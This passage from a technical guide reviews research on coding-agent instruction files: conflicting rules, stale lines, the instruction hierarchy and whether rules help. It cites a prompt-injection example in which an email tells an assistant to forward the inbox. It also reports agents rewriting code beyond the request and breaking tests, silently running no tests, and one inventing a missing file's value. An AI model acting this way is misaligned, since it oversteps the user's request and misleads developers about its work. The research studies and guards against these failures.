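2. **Group them.** The rules form 81,810 pairs. VeriSpec sorts them by topic and authority level into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules, which contain at most 10,400 pairs. A rule can belong to several topics, as 162 of the 405 did.
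3. **Verify.** A model, Claude Opus 5, examines each group. To report a conflict, it has to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response satisfies both, and show that the surrounding text doesn't settle the matter.

The third stage applies the idea of a boundary condition, with the described situation as B. Xie and colleagues kept the rules in ordinary language because formal logic loses distinctions such as the one between "may" and "should".

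Opus 5 examined each group five times and reported 13 different conflicts. Two reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else in the user's text unchanged, while another requires working code. The model can't obey both, and it can't add a note about the error because the user asked for only code.

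The researchers also ran simpler versions of the method, giving each one five attempts.

| What the model worked from | Had to describe a situation | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document, as a coding agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| The whole document, in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| The text of one section at a time | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
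| Extracted rules, grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| Extracted rules, grouped by topic | Yes | 13 | 5 |

Without the requirement to give a situation, a reviewer would have had to read 221 reports to find three real conflicts. Grouping the rules by section found only the one conflict whose rules were in the same section. When given the whole document, the model often missed a nearby exception that resolved the apparent conflict.

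Even the full method produced more false alarms than real conflicts, and nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains. Repeating the search helped, because the five passes produced 17 reports of 13 different conflicts, so at least nine of the 13 came up only once.

Most instruction files are much shorter than the Model Spec. An average set has about 30 rules, only slightly more than one of VeriSpec's larger groups, so a maintainer can probably skip the grouping and give a model the whole file. The required situation is still worth keeping, and a prompt can ask for it directly:

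```
List the pairs of rules in these files that conflict. For each pair, give:
1. both rules, word for word
2. a realistic task in this repository where both apply
3. why no way of doing that task satisfies both
4. any other line that settles which rule to follow
Leave out a pair if you can't supply 2 and 3, or if you find a line for 4.
```

VeriSpec compares only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec states which level takes precedence. This restriction doesn't carry over to Claude Code, which may follow either file when a user's file and a project's file disagree. A maintainer should therefore include both files in the comparison.

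### Comparing a new rule with the old ones

A team might instead show a model each new rule and ask which existing rules it conflicts with. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on twelve general rules for small Python functions. One rule was that a function should preserve the type of number it receives. Another was that invalid input, including "type violations", must raise an exception.

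The two rules clash in a function called `octagonal_number`. With only the first rule in the prompt, both models wrote code that returned 29.75 for the input 3.5, as intended. With all twelve rules, both wrote code that rejected 3.5 because it wasn't a whole number. Mitsui then removed the other rules one at a time. Only removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer on both models.

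When Mitsui presented the first rule as a new addition and asked for conflicts, neither model named the rule about invalid input in five attempts. The two rules share no words, and they conflict only if 3.5 counts as a type violation. Both models treated it as one when writing the code, but not when comparing the rules.

The models did better on the eleven conflicts that Mitsui deliberately wrote as opposites of existing rules. One model found nine and the other found five. These conflicts were probably easier to recognise than ones that arise by accident. There was only one real conflict, so the result doesn't give a general miss rate.

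Running the code exposed the real conflict immediately, because the result changed from 29.75 to an error. A maintainer can similarly keep a small task with a known correct outcome for each important rule and rerun these tasks after adding a new rule. It takes several runs to be sure. In a second case, two removals each seemed to fix the problem after three runs, but after nine runs only one proved reliable.

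Mitsui also found that ten of the twelve deliberately opposed rules had no effect on the code. However, the functions were small and shared no code, so the result may not hold for a large project where many rules affect the same files.

### Checking the `tally` files

Eight lines in the two `tally` files tell the agent to do or avoid something, namely lines 2 to 8 of AGENTS.md and the YAPF line in CLAUDE.md. That makes 28 pairs to check for conflicts, and listing the files each line affects rules out most of them.

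| Line | Files it affects |
|---|---|
| 2. Run the tests | None |
| 3. Add a test with every change | `tests/` |
| 4. Use `print()` for progress messages | `tally/` |
| 5. Format with Black | All Python files |
| 6. Never cache exchange rates | `tally/` |
| 7. Do not edit `tests/` | `tests/` |
| 8. Write readable code | All code, but too vague to conflict with anything |
| CLAUDE.md: format with YAPF | All Python files |

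Leaving out lines 2 and 8, and pairs whose lines apply to different folders, reduces the 28 pairs to 11. Two of these are the known conflicts, one between lines 3 and 7 and the other between Black and YAPF.

The list also shows a possible conflict between lines 5 and 7 that is easy to overlook. If an agent runs Black on the whole project, it may reformat files in `tests/`, which line 7 forbids. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, because the agent can format only the files it has changed, so the prompt above should leave this pair out. But an agent may well run `black .` without considering line 7, so the maintainers should still change line 5 to "Format the files you change with Black."

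### Resolving a conflict

It helps to ask why each rule exists before changing either one. Van Lamsweerde describes an older procedure in which analysts trace a conflict between requirements to the goals behind them, then look for a compromise between those goals or a substitute goal. Ana wants every change to have a test, and Ben wants to stop agents from weakening tests. These aims are compatible, and the two rules conflict only in their wording.

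The maintainers have five ways to resolve the conflict.

| Repair | Example for lines 3 and 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State a priority | "If these rules conflict, do not edit `tests/`." | Line 3 almost never applies |
| Narrow the scope | Line 7 becomes "Do not change or delete existing tests." | Meets both aims |
| Add an exception | "Do not edit `tests/`, except to add tests for your change." | Meets both aims |
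| Merge the rules | "Add a test with every change, but do not change or delete existing tests." | Meets both aims and keeps them together |
| Delete a rule | Remove line 7 | Agents may weaken tests again |

Giving one rule priority over another works best when the two rarely conflict. In the mine, "methane takes priority over high water" leaves the rule about water in force on most days. But lines 3 and 7 conflict whenever line 3 applies, so giving line 7 priority would effectively delete line 3. A priority works only if the model detects the conflict, which both of Mitsui's models failed to do.

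Narrowing a rule's scope resolves a conflict without relying on the model to detect it. For the TodoWrite contradiction, Mason recommends excluding commits and pull requests from the general requirement. Mitsui has some direct evidence for precise wording. In one comparison, the models followed general rules, such as one about invalid input, in 17 of 19 cases. They followed the rules in all 19 when the wording stated exactly what was covered, as in "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError".

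An exception has much the same effect, but it should be on the same line as the rule. VeriSpec's simpler versions often missed exceptions stated elsewhere in the document, and a coding agent might do the same. When a rule has three or four exceptions, it is probably clearer to rewrite it.

Merging suits rules that repeat each other, such as the 13 repetitions in Claude Code's prompt. Merging rules in different formats takes some care. In half of the section pairs that Shanto and colleagues examined, the two sections held different but compatible information, so discarding either one would have lost information. A team that decides to keep one shared file should therefore combine the old files line by line.

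Deleting a rule is right when it is stale or nobody wants it. If `tally`'s maintainers confirm that they use Black, they can delete the YAPF line.

A repair can create a new conflict, so the maintainers should think of a few tasks that would test the repaired rule. Suppose they adopt the merged rule, and a user then asks the agent to round totals to whole euros. An existing test that expects cents will fail, and the agent isn't allowed to change it. The rule needs one more sentence: "If your change makes an existing test wrong, ask before changing the test."

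## What agents do with a stale instruction

An agent working on `tally` receives line 4, "Use print() for progress messages", and then opens source files that use `logging`. In experiments, agents in this position nearly always follow the instruction file, even when they notice that the code conflicts with it. A stale path, like the one in line 2, has a milder effect. The agent tries it, gets an error and finds the right folder, but usually doesn't tell anyone that the file is wrong.

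### The instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to trust some kinds of message more than others, mainly to protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in text that the model will read while it works. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains a command to forward every email in the inbox to a stranger, and a model that treats all text alike may obey.

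The instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by rank. A system message outranks a user's message, which outranks a tool's output, such as a web page or file. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of conflicts. In many of them, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. They treated every instruction inside search results as one to ignore.

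OpenAI has since added a level for developers, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule as a procedure:

```
system > developer > user > tool

B(i) = B(i-1) ∩ C(i)   if at least one response is in both sets
B(i) = B(i-1)          otherwise
```

The model starts with the highest-level instructions and works down. It obeys a lower-level instruction if some response would satisfy both that instruction and the higher levels, and ignores it otherwise. Training GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between levels raised its average score for keeping to the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Models learn much the same ranking from ordinary training data, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), because the responses in it mostly obey system and user instructions.

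Claude Code and Codex both put the instruction file in a user message, while source code reaches the model only as tool output. Claude Code also introduces the instruction files with a statement that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Xiaonan Xu and Wenjing Wu, in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, argue that agents follow stale lines because the instruction file outranks the code. In `tally`, line 4 of the instruction file limits acceptable changes to those that use `print()`, and the `logging` calls in the code rank too low to remove that limit.

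This explanation is incomplete, because the hierarchy ranks instructions and a `logging` call in a source file isn't an instruction. The agent may follow line 4 because it is the only instruction on the subject, in which case the ranking would make no difference.

OpenAI's stated policy is also more flexible than the ranking suggests. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), tool output has no authority by default, but a user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives some authority to AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments. An instruction "suspected to be mistaken" doesn't apply, so a model that followed this policy could disregard line 4 after reading the code. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and in the experiments agents rarely disregarded a stale line.

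### Written rules against existing code

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a written standard conflicted with existing code. The workspace had a file called STYLE.md with ten rules for things such as rounding money, recording times and naming functions. The existing code broke either four of the rules or all ten. A script gave the agent one task at a time, and each task required new code to which all ten rules applied, so the agent had to choose between the standard and the existing code every time.

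In 39 trials, covering three models in one harness and a second harness, the agents followed the written rule every time it conflicted with the code. To test whether the agents were simply recognising good practice, the researchers paired sensible rules with bad code in some trials and bad rules with good code in others. The agents followed the bad rules too, calculating money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, and recording times without a time zone.

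Another experiment measured how much harm a wrong standard does. The existing code used the better form throughout, and each condition had ten trials of twelve tasks.

| What the agent had besides the code | Decisions scored | Share written the better way |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

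Without a standard, agents wrote the better form only a third of the time, although the code contained examples of it, so a correct written rule is worth having. A wrong rule is worse than no rule, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That holds for their STYLE.md, in which all the contested rules were wrong. But a real instruction file with two stale lines also contains correct ones, and deleting the whole file could do more harm than the stale lines do, so it is safer to decide line by line what to delete.

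The experiment also casts doubt on the hierarchy as a full explanation. The agents were told to reread STYLE.md for each task, so they apparently read the standard through a file-reading tool, as they did the code. If so, the two sources had the same rank, and the agents still followed the standard over the code. The instruction to read it may have given it authority, or its wording as a set of rules may have mattered. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether agents respond to a standard's authority, its form or the order in which they read the two sources.

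### Forty projects with outdated conventions

Xu and Wu tested the same kind of conflict with real instruction files. They wrote 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, passing tests and a request for a new feature. In each project, the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code consistently used another. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, including how to report progress, how to store money and how a function signals an error.

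Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions. In some projects the file asked for `print()` and the code used `logging`, and in others it was the reverse, so a model's general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the result. The feature requests described only what the program should do, and building each feature involved four or five choices between the two conventions.

The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each built every feature twice under normal conditions and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified the new code, and Opus 5.5 judged whether each final reply mentioned a conflict, without knowing which condition it came from.

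| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the extra sentence** | | |
| Choices that followed the stale file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs that named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 78.8% |
| **With the extra sentence** | | |
| Choices that followed the code | 94.4% | 88.3% |
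| Runs that named the conflict | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% |

Under normal conditions, 649 of the 720 choices (90.1%) followed the stale file. Agents don't need the emphatic introduction that Claude Code adds to follow a stale file, because Codex adds nothing like it and followed the file more often. The main exceptions were the conventions on money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

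Claude Code had nearly always noticed the conflict between the code and CLAUDE.md. One reply listed four existing modules that use `logging` and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md". The agent had compared the two correctly but treated the code as wrong. A developer who reads that reply learns about the conflict only after the agent has added more code in the old style.

Codex followed the file without comment in 60 of its 80 runs. In the other 20, it changed the code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Those 20 runs came from 12 of the 40 projects. In one project, Codex replaced the type `Column` with plain text constants, and the tests could no longer import it.

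After each run, the researchers restored the project's original tests. A run counted as failing if it failed those tests or the researchers' own tests for the new feature. The original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. These failures show that the agent changed code that other parts of a real project might depend on, when the user had only asked for a feature. They don't prove that the agent left failing tests behind, because it could have updated the tests along with the code.

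### The precedence sentence

The extra sentence is a precedence sentence, an instruction on which source to follow when the documentation and the existing code disagree. The agent must "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list in its final reply every inconsistency it found. Xu and Wu put the sentence in `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` for Codex.

The share of choices that followed the code rose by 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9), from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents also used slightly fewer tool calls. Xu and Wu take this as support for their account, since the sentence is given as an instruction and so has the same standing as the stale line. But a model that follows the most relevant instruction would behave the same way. A more decisive test would put the same stale line in AGENTS.md in some runs and in an ordinary file that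 the agent has to open in others.

The main limitation for maintainers is that the file was the outdated source in every project. Teams often change a rule before they change the code. Suppose `tally`'s maintainers had decided to adopt `logging`, updated AGENTS.md that day and planned to convert the old modules over the next month. An agent should follow the file during that month.

Such a project could look to an agent just like those in the experiment, with consistent code and an instruction file that disagrees with it. If agents behaved the same way there, the sentence would raise the share of choices that copy the *outdated* convention from 4.2% to 91.4%, doing as much harm as it did good in the experiment.

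It could also weaken rules that the code breaks. If an old module in `tally` saved exchange rates to disk despite line 6, an agent could treat that module as the convention and save them too, possibly in breach of the supplier's contract. The study didn't cover half-converted projects either. In `tally`, 18 progress messages use `logging` and two use `print()`, and the sentence doesn't settle which to follow.

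A team that is changing a convention can describe the disagreement in the file itself:

```
New code uses logging for progress messages.
Older modules still use print(). Don't copy them.
```

Nobody has tested whether agents would still follow this note if a developer's personal file contained a precedence sentence. Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either file when the two conflict. The personal file also applies to every project on the developer's machine, so a sentence added because of one neglected project affects well-maintained ones too.

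Xu and Wu suggest that harness makers put the rule in the system prompt so that users don't have to add it. That would help wherever the file is out of date, but it would also expose every user to the migration problem. For a team that knows which lines are doubtful, a project-level sentence limited to particular conventions seems better, although such a team could usually just correct the lines.

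### Three real lines that named old paths

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied stale lines that agents can recognize as stale by trying them. Their three cases were pyflow's test command, cog's file location and aghub's procedure for adding a component, all of which named paths that had moved. They prepared 22 tasks, each a bug that the project's own tests could detect, and ran every task with the line left stale, corrected to the new path, or removed.

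Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did the tasks in Claude Code, with five to seven runs per version of each task and 732 runs in total. The prompt contained only a bug report. Some reports named the broken function, and others described only the general area of the fault.

| Line | Runs that used the old path: stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
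| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used a stale line mainly when their task led them to it. Every fix in pyflow ended with a test run, so nearly every agent used the stale test command. No task in cog required the file that had moved, so the result there doesn't show that stale file locations are harmless in general.

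In the aghub runs, both models used the old folder less often when the bug report named the broken function. When the report described only the general area, Haiku used the old folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When it named the function, Haiku searched for the function by name and used the old folder in 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still used it in 12 of 20, even though the report also named the module where the function now was.

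Agents used an old path in 133 runs but cited the instruction file before first using the path in only 2 of them. A developer reading the session record will therefore often see a strange detour with no sign that the instruction file caused it.

Removing the line prevented most uses of the old path, but in aghub, agents still guessed the old folder from the code's structure in 20 of 80 runs. Only correcting the line eliminated the problem.

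The agents often shortened test output with `tail` or `head`, which hid the failure of pyflow's stale command. In 64 of the 80 runs with that command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag any of these calls as an error. Haiku often discarded the error message as well.

The first check after the fix tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. All 40 runs with the stale command later included real tests, but an agent that accepted the first result could have delivered an untested fix.

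Agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and the success rate did not differ detectably between the three versions of the line. In four of the pyflow tasks, Sonnet produced the same patch, character for character, in all 15 runs. A maintainer looking at the test results or the code would not have seen that anything was wrong.

Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 later reached the current one, typically within two more calls. Most found it by searching the repository. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch. None proposed correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents were asked to fix a bug, not to maintain the file, so these results show only their default behavior.

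### Documentation debt and its interest

Mehtiyev and colleagues describe a stale line as documentation debt. The principal is the work needed to correct the line, which was a one-line edit in their cases. The interest is the extra work an agent does each time it encounters the line. Because the agents recovered without correcting the file, the next session would repeat that work.

With the stale test command, Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Token use, which measures how much text the model processes, was 195,000 compared with 152,000. The total interest depends on how often agents reach the line:

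```
total extra calls = extra calls per encounter
                    × share of sessions that reach the line
                    × number of sessions
```

The study measured only the extra calls per encounter, so the other two numbers have to come from the project.

| Sessions that reach the line | Extra calls at 2 each | Extra tokens at 43,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 430,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.3 million |
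| 1,000 | 2,000 | 43 million |

In `tally`, line 2 became stale on 12 May, 148 working days before 5 December. If the three maintainers each ran two sessions a day that used the test command, there would have been 888 sessions and nearly 1,800 extra calls, about two per session. Even if an agent needed twenty calls to find and correct the line, the correction would save that many calls within ten sessions.

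These totals are only illustrative, because the two-call estimate is exploratory and comes from one model and one command. Its 95% interval excluded zero, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The difference in tokens wasn't statistically significant, and many of the tokens in these totals are repeated context, which vendors bill at a much lower rate. Haiku made fewer calls with the stale command, 16.0 compared with 18.2, but its runs varied too much to draw a conclusion from this difference.

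The estimates for aghub are equally tentative. With the stale procedure, both models made about two extra calls when the bug report was vague, and almost none when the report named the function. A maintainer with little time should therefore start with lines that nearly every task uses, such as test and build commands.

Deleting the stale test command didn't save Sonnet any calls. It used 7.8 per run with or without the command, because after the deletion it had to work out how to run the tests itself. Correcting the command was the only repair that reduced the work. Likewise, in the STYLE.md experiment, a correct standard did far better than none.

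An agent that follows a stale convention, such as `tally`'s line 4, doesn't waste any calls, but it leaves behind code that someone will have to convert. On 21 July, the repair required changing one line of AGENTS.md. By December, it also required converting the two `print()` calls that Claude had added in September. The repair grows as agents keep following the convention, whereas the work of correcting a stale path usually stays the same.

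### Why the studies found different behaviour

The experiments differ in what happens to an agent that follows the stale line.

| Study | What was wrong | Result of following it | How often agents followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Rules on coding practice | Worse code, no error | Every contested decision in 39 trials |
| Xu and Wu | Coding conventions | Code that doesn't match the project, usually no error | 90.1% of choices |
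| Mehtiyev and colleagues | A test command | No tests run | 78 of 80 runs |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | A folder in a procedure | The folder is missing | 55 of 80 runs |
| Mehtiyev and colleagues | A file location | Not needed for the task | 0 of 84 runs |

Code can work whether the agent follows a stale convention or the current one, so the agent has no practical reason to reconsider, and it has to make this choice every time it writes code of that kind. When a path is stale, the agent finds the error as soon as it checks the repository, and it adjusts. Stale paths therefore mostly affect how an agent works, while stale conventions affect the code it delivers.

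The difference in reporting is harder to explain. Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs when it concerned a convention, but in only 17 of the 71 runs in which it used an old path. A likely reason is that a conflict over conventions is still visible in the finished code, where a reviewer might ask about it, while a wrong path has already been fixed by the time the agent writes its summary.

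The timing of the 17 reports fits this explanation. All of them came from the 20 pyflow runs in which the bug report named the broken function. In those runs, Sonnet usually came across the stale command near the end, while checking its fix. In the 20 runs with a vague bug report, it came across the command at the start, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it afterwards. But the two kinds of bug report belonged to different tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

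From these results, a maintainer can predict that nearly every agent working in `tally` will try the command in line 2, fail and find the tests in the new folder. For line 4, Claude Code will probably add `print()` and mention the conflict. Codex will probably add `print()` without comment, but it might also convert the existing `logging` calls back to `print()`. Changing the model or harness could change these outcomes, particularly whether the agent mentions the conflict.

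### Agent behaviour that would expose stale lines

An agent is well placed to notice a stale line because it often reads the instruction file and the relevant code in the same session. Ideally, it would check a description against the code before acting on it. Xu and Wu recommend that model developers train models to do this with lines such as "We use print for progress messages". Line 4 of `tally` would be a hard case because it is worded as a rule.

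Paths are easier, since nobody has to decide whether the file or the code is right. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that a harness could flag missing paths when it loads the file, and that agents should treat "no tests ran" as a failure. They also suggest a shell setting called `pipefail`:

```
set -o pipefail
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

With this setting, the shell reports a failure if any program in the pipeline fails, so `tail` can no longer mask a `pytest` failure. The researchers haven't tested any of these safeguards.

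An agent that notices a mismatch should tell the user. The precedence sentence raised the number of runs in which the agent did so from 81 of 160 to all 160. Xu and Wu tested the sentence's two parts only together, so it isn't known whether a request to report mismatches would work as well alone. That request would carry less risk, since it doesn't tell the agent to prefer the code in the middle of a migration.

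How readily agents report problems also depends on the model. In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues removed every fact that a task required and counted how often the agent said it couldn't continue. Opus said so in all eight runs, Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI in none of eight. Haiku said so once, and in three other runs it created the missing file with an invented value. If a stale line names a deleted file, an agent that does this could recreate the file and make the line look correct again.

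The most useful report would also include a correction, which none of the 133 replies in the path study did. A team can ask for one in the instruction file:

```
If a path or command in this file doesn't work, or a description
doesn't match the code, mention it at the end of your reply.
Quote the line and propose a replacement. Don't edit this file.
```

This wording is untested too. It leaves the decision to a person because the agent can't always tell an outdated convention from a planned one. Someone still has to receive these proposals and act on them.

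Claude Code can also look for stale lines on request. According to Anthropic, the command `/doctor prompt-audit`, available from version 2.1.283, searches the instruction files for references to missing files and commands, for contradictions, and for advice written for older models. It proposes edits but applies them only when the user asks. For `tally`, the audit should catch the dead path in line 2. It may well miss line 4, because the function named there still exists.

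## Judging whether a rule is still worth keeping

Excess rules are those that agents would do just as well without. To find them, a maintainer has to weigh each rule's drawbacks against the difference it makes.

### What a rule costs and what it buys

The text of a single rule uses very few tokens. A 20-word rule is roughly 27 tokens. The harness sends it with every model call, so over 40 calls it adds about 1,080 input tokens, mostly billed at the low rate for repeated context. For comparison, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured a median of 116,609 input tokens for Codex on small tasks with no instruction file.

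Obeying a rule usually costs more than reading it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more files and took about three more steps per task. On average, agent-generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and files from the projects' developers raised it by about 19%. Some of that extra cost is intended, as when a rule tells the agent to run the tests.

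A rule also competes with the other rules for the model's attention, though the evidence on how much this matters is mixed.

A rule's value is the difference between what the agent does with it and without it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), a rule told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. In sessions without an instruction file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any compliance was due to the rule. For `tally`'s line 8, "Write clean, readable code", the difference could be zero.

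### Experiments with whole files

Most experiments compare an entire instruction file with no file. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues in popular Python projects. They added 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. An agent succeeded if its change passed the tests.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but developers' files outperformed generated ones by more than chance would readily explain. The results for developers' files don't support the claim, in the abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md* on the ICLR conference site, that context files "tend to reduce task success rates".

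Lulla and colleagues measured speed instead. They gave Codex 124 tasks based on merged pull requests of at most 100 changed lines, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds rather than 99 and produced 17% fewer output tokens, while median input tokens rose by 3%. They looked through 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt, but didn't test whether the code was correct.

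Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, drawn from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 288 runs in total.

| Guidance | Claude Code, runs that passed | Codex, runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The full AGENTS.md in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
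| Wiki pages to read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, because Khatri's simulation showed it would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more informative. The agents had failed because of engineering mistakes, such as a bug in a new compiler optimisation, and a fact in AGENTS.md wouldn't have helped.

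One line did seem to change how Claude Code worked. The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code started the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and finished 23% sooner. This finding is tentative because it covers only five tasks and Khatri noticed it after the fact.

### Random rules and curated rules

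In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the rules matters. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts, so that rules could either raise or lower its success rate.

| Rules in CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Hand-written best practices | 63.8% |
| Three random rule files from GitHub | 63.8% |
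| Popular rule files | 60.3% |
| Rules for the wrong kind of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right kind of programming | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Original CLAUDE.md files, not reformatted | 56.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from having rules at all, perhaps because any instructions on the subject make the model more careful. Their evidence is that all seven sets of rules did better than the run without rules, which they calculate would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. No single set differs significantly from that run.

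That calculation treats the seven comparisons as independent, but they all use the same baseline. If the run without rules scored low by chance, all seven would look like improvements. That may well have happened, because in the paper's next experiment the same 58 tasks without rules averaged 60.3% over three attempts. Against that average, two sets of rules did better, one did the same and four did worse. A simpler reading is that neither the random nor the curated rules had a measurable effect on these tasks.

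The paper's title refers to a further experiment, which removed each of 18 curated rules in turn and reran 35 tasks. Removing any one of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. Removing any one of four others, all positive instructions such as "Handle edge cases", raised it by more than 5 points. Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

With 35 tasks, a different result on two is enough to cross the 5-point line. Only "Do not refactor unrelated code" had a large effect, 20 points, and Zhang and colleagues note that even this wouldn't be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern disappears with a 10-point line. This evidence is too weak to justify rewriting positive rules as prohibitions.

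### Why the results disagree

The first reason is that the studies measure different things. An agent can finish sooner without solving more tasks, so Lulla and colleagues' results don't contradict the success rates in the other studies.

The three studies that used Codex all measured effort, but their results disagree. Lulla and colleagues found Codex faster with an instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.2 took more steps and cost more, at $0.54 per task instead of $0.38, though both averages are imprecise. Khatri found no change in time or in the number of tool calls. Since all three used Codex, the harness alone can't explain the disagreement. The tasks are a likelier cause, since Lulla and colleagues used only small changes. They also kept only instruction files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description.

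The choice of tasks affects success rates too. If an agent always passes a task or always fails it, an instruction file can't change the result. Which tasks have mixed results differs from agent to agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six had mixed results for only one of the two. A set of tasks that reveals an effect in Codex may therefore not reveal one in Claude Code.

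Most importantly, the tests in these experiments check whether the program works, but many rules cover other things, such as using `logging` instead of `print()`, and the tests pass either way. In the STYLE.md experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, a correct written standard made agents follow the better practice far more often, but a pass rate might have shown no change. The lack of an effect on success is therefore good evidence against general problem-solving advice but weak evidence against house conventions.

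All four studies also used models older than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6, so the size of any effect may have changed.

### Code quality in projects with committed configuration

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied longer-term quality in open-source projects that had started using coding agents. They compared how each project changed over time with how similar projects that hadn't adopted agents changed, and split the adopters by whether they had committed any AI configuration, such as an instruction file. The figures below cover only projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent.

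| Change after adopting agents | No committed configuration | Some committed configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (a score for how hard code is to follow) | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues warn against concluding that a few pages of rules halve the damage, because teams that write instruction files may also review code more strictly or use better models. The projects with configuration were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55 for those without.

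Timing also complicates the comparison. Only 3.8% of the configured projects in this group had committed any configuration before the month they adopted agents, so some of the change measured in the rest may have happened before they had rules. If teams wrote rules because their code was getting worse, the comparison could understate the rules' benefit.

The gap between the two complexity estimates is uncertain. If the estimates are independent, their published standard errors imply that a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The study also recorded only whether configuration existed, so it can't help anyone choose between two rules in a file.

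### Whether agents follow the rules

A rule that agents ignore has no benefit. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex against the instruction files in force at the time. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script to check each instruction. Many instructions were dropped during this process.

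| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Extracted from 621 versions of instruction files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from a commit | 6,552 |
| With a checking script that passed validation | 4,123 |
| With at least one commit they applied to | 2,053 |

Average compliance for the remaining instructions was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Compliance was higher for Copilot (66.0%) than for Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%).

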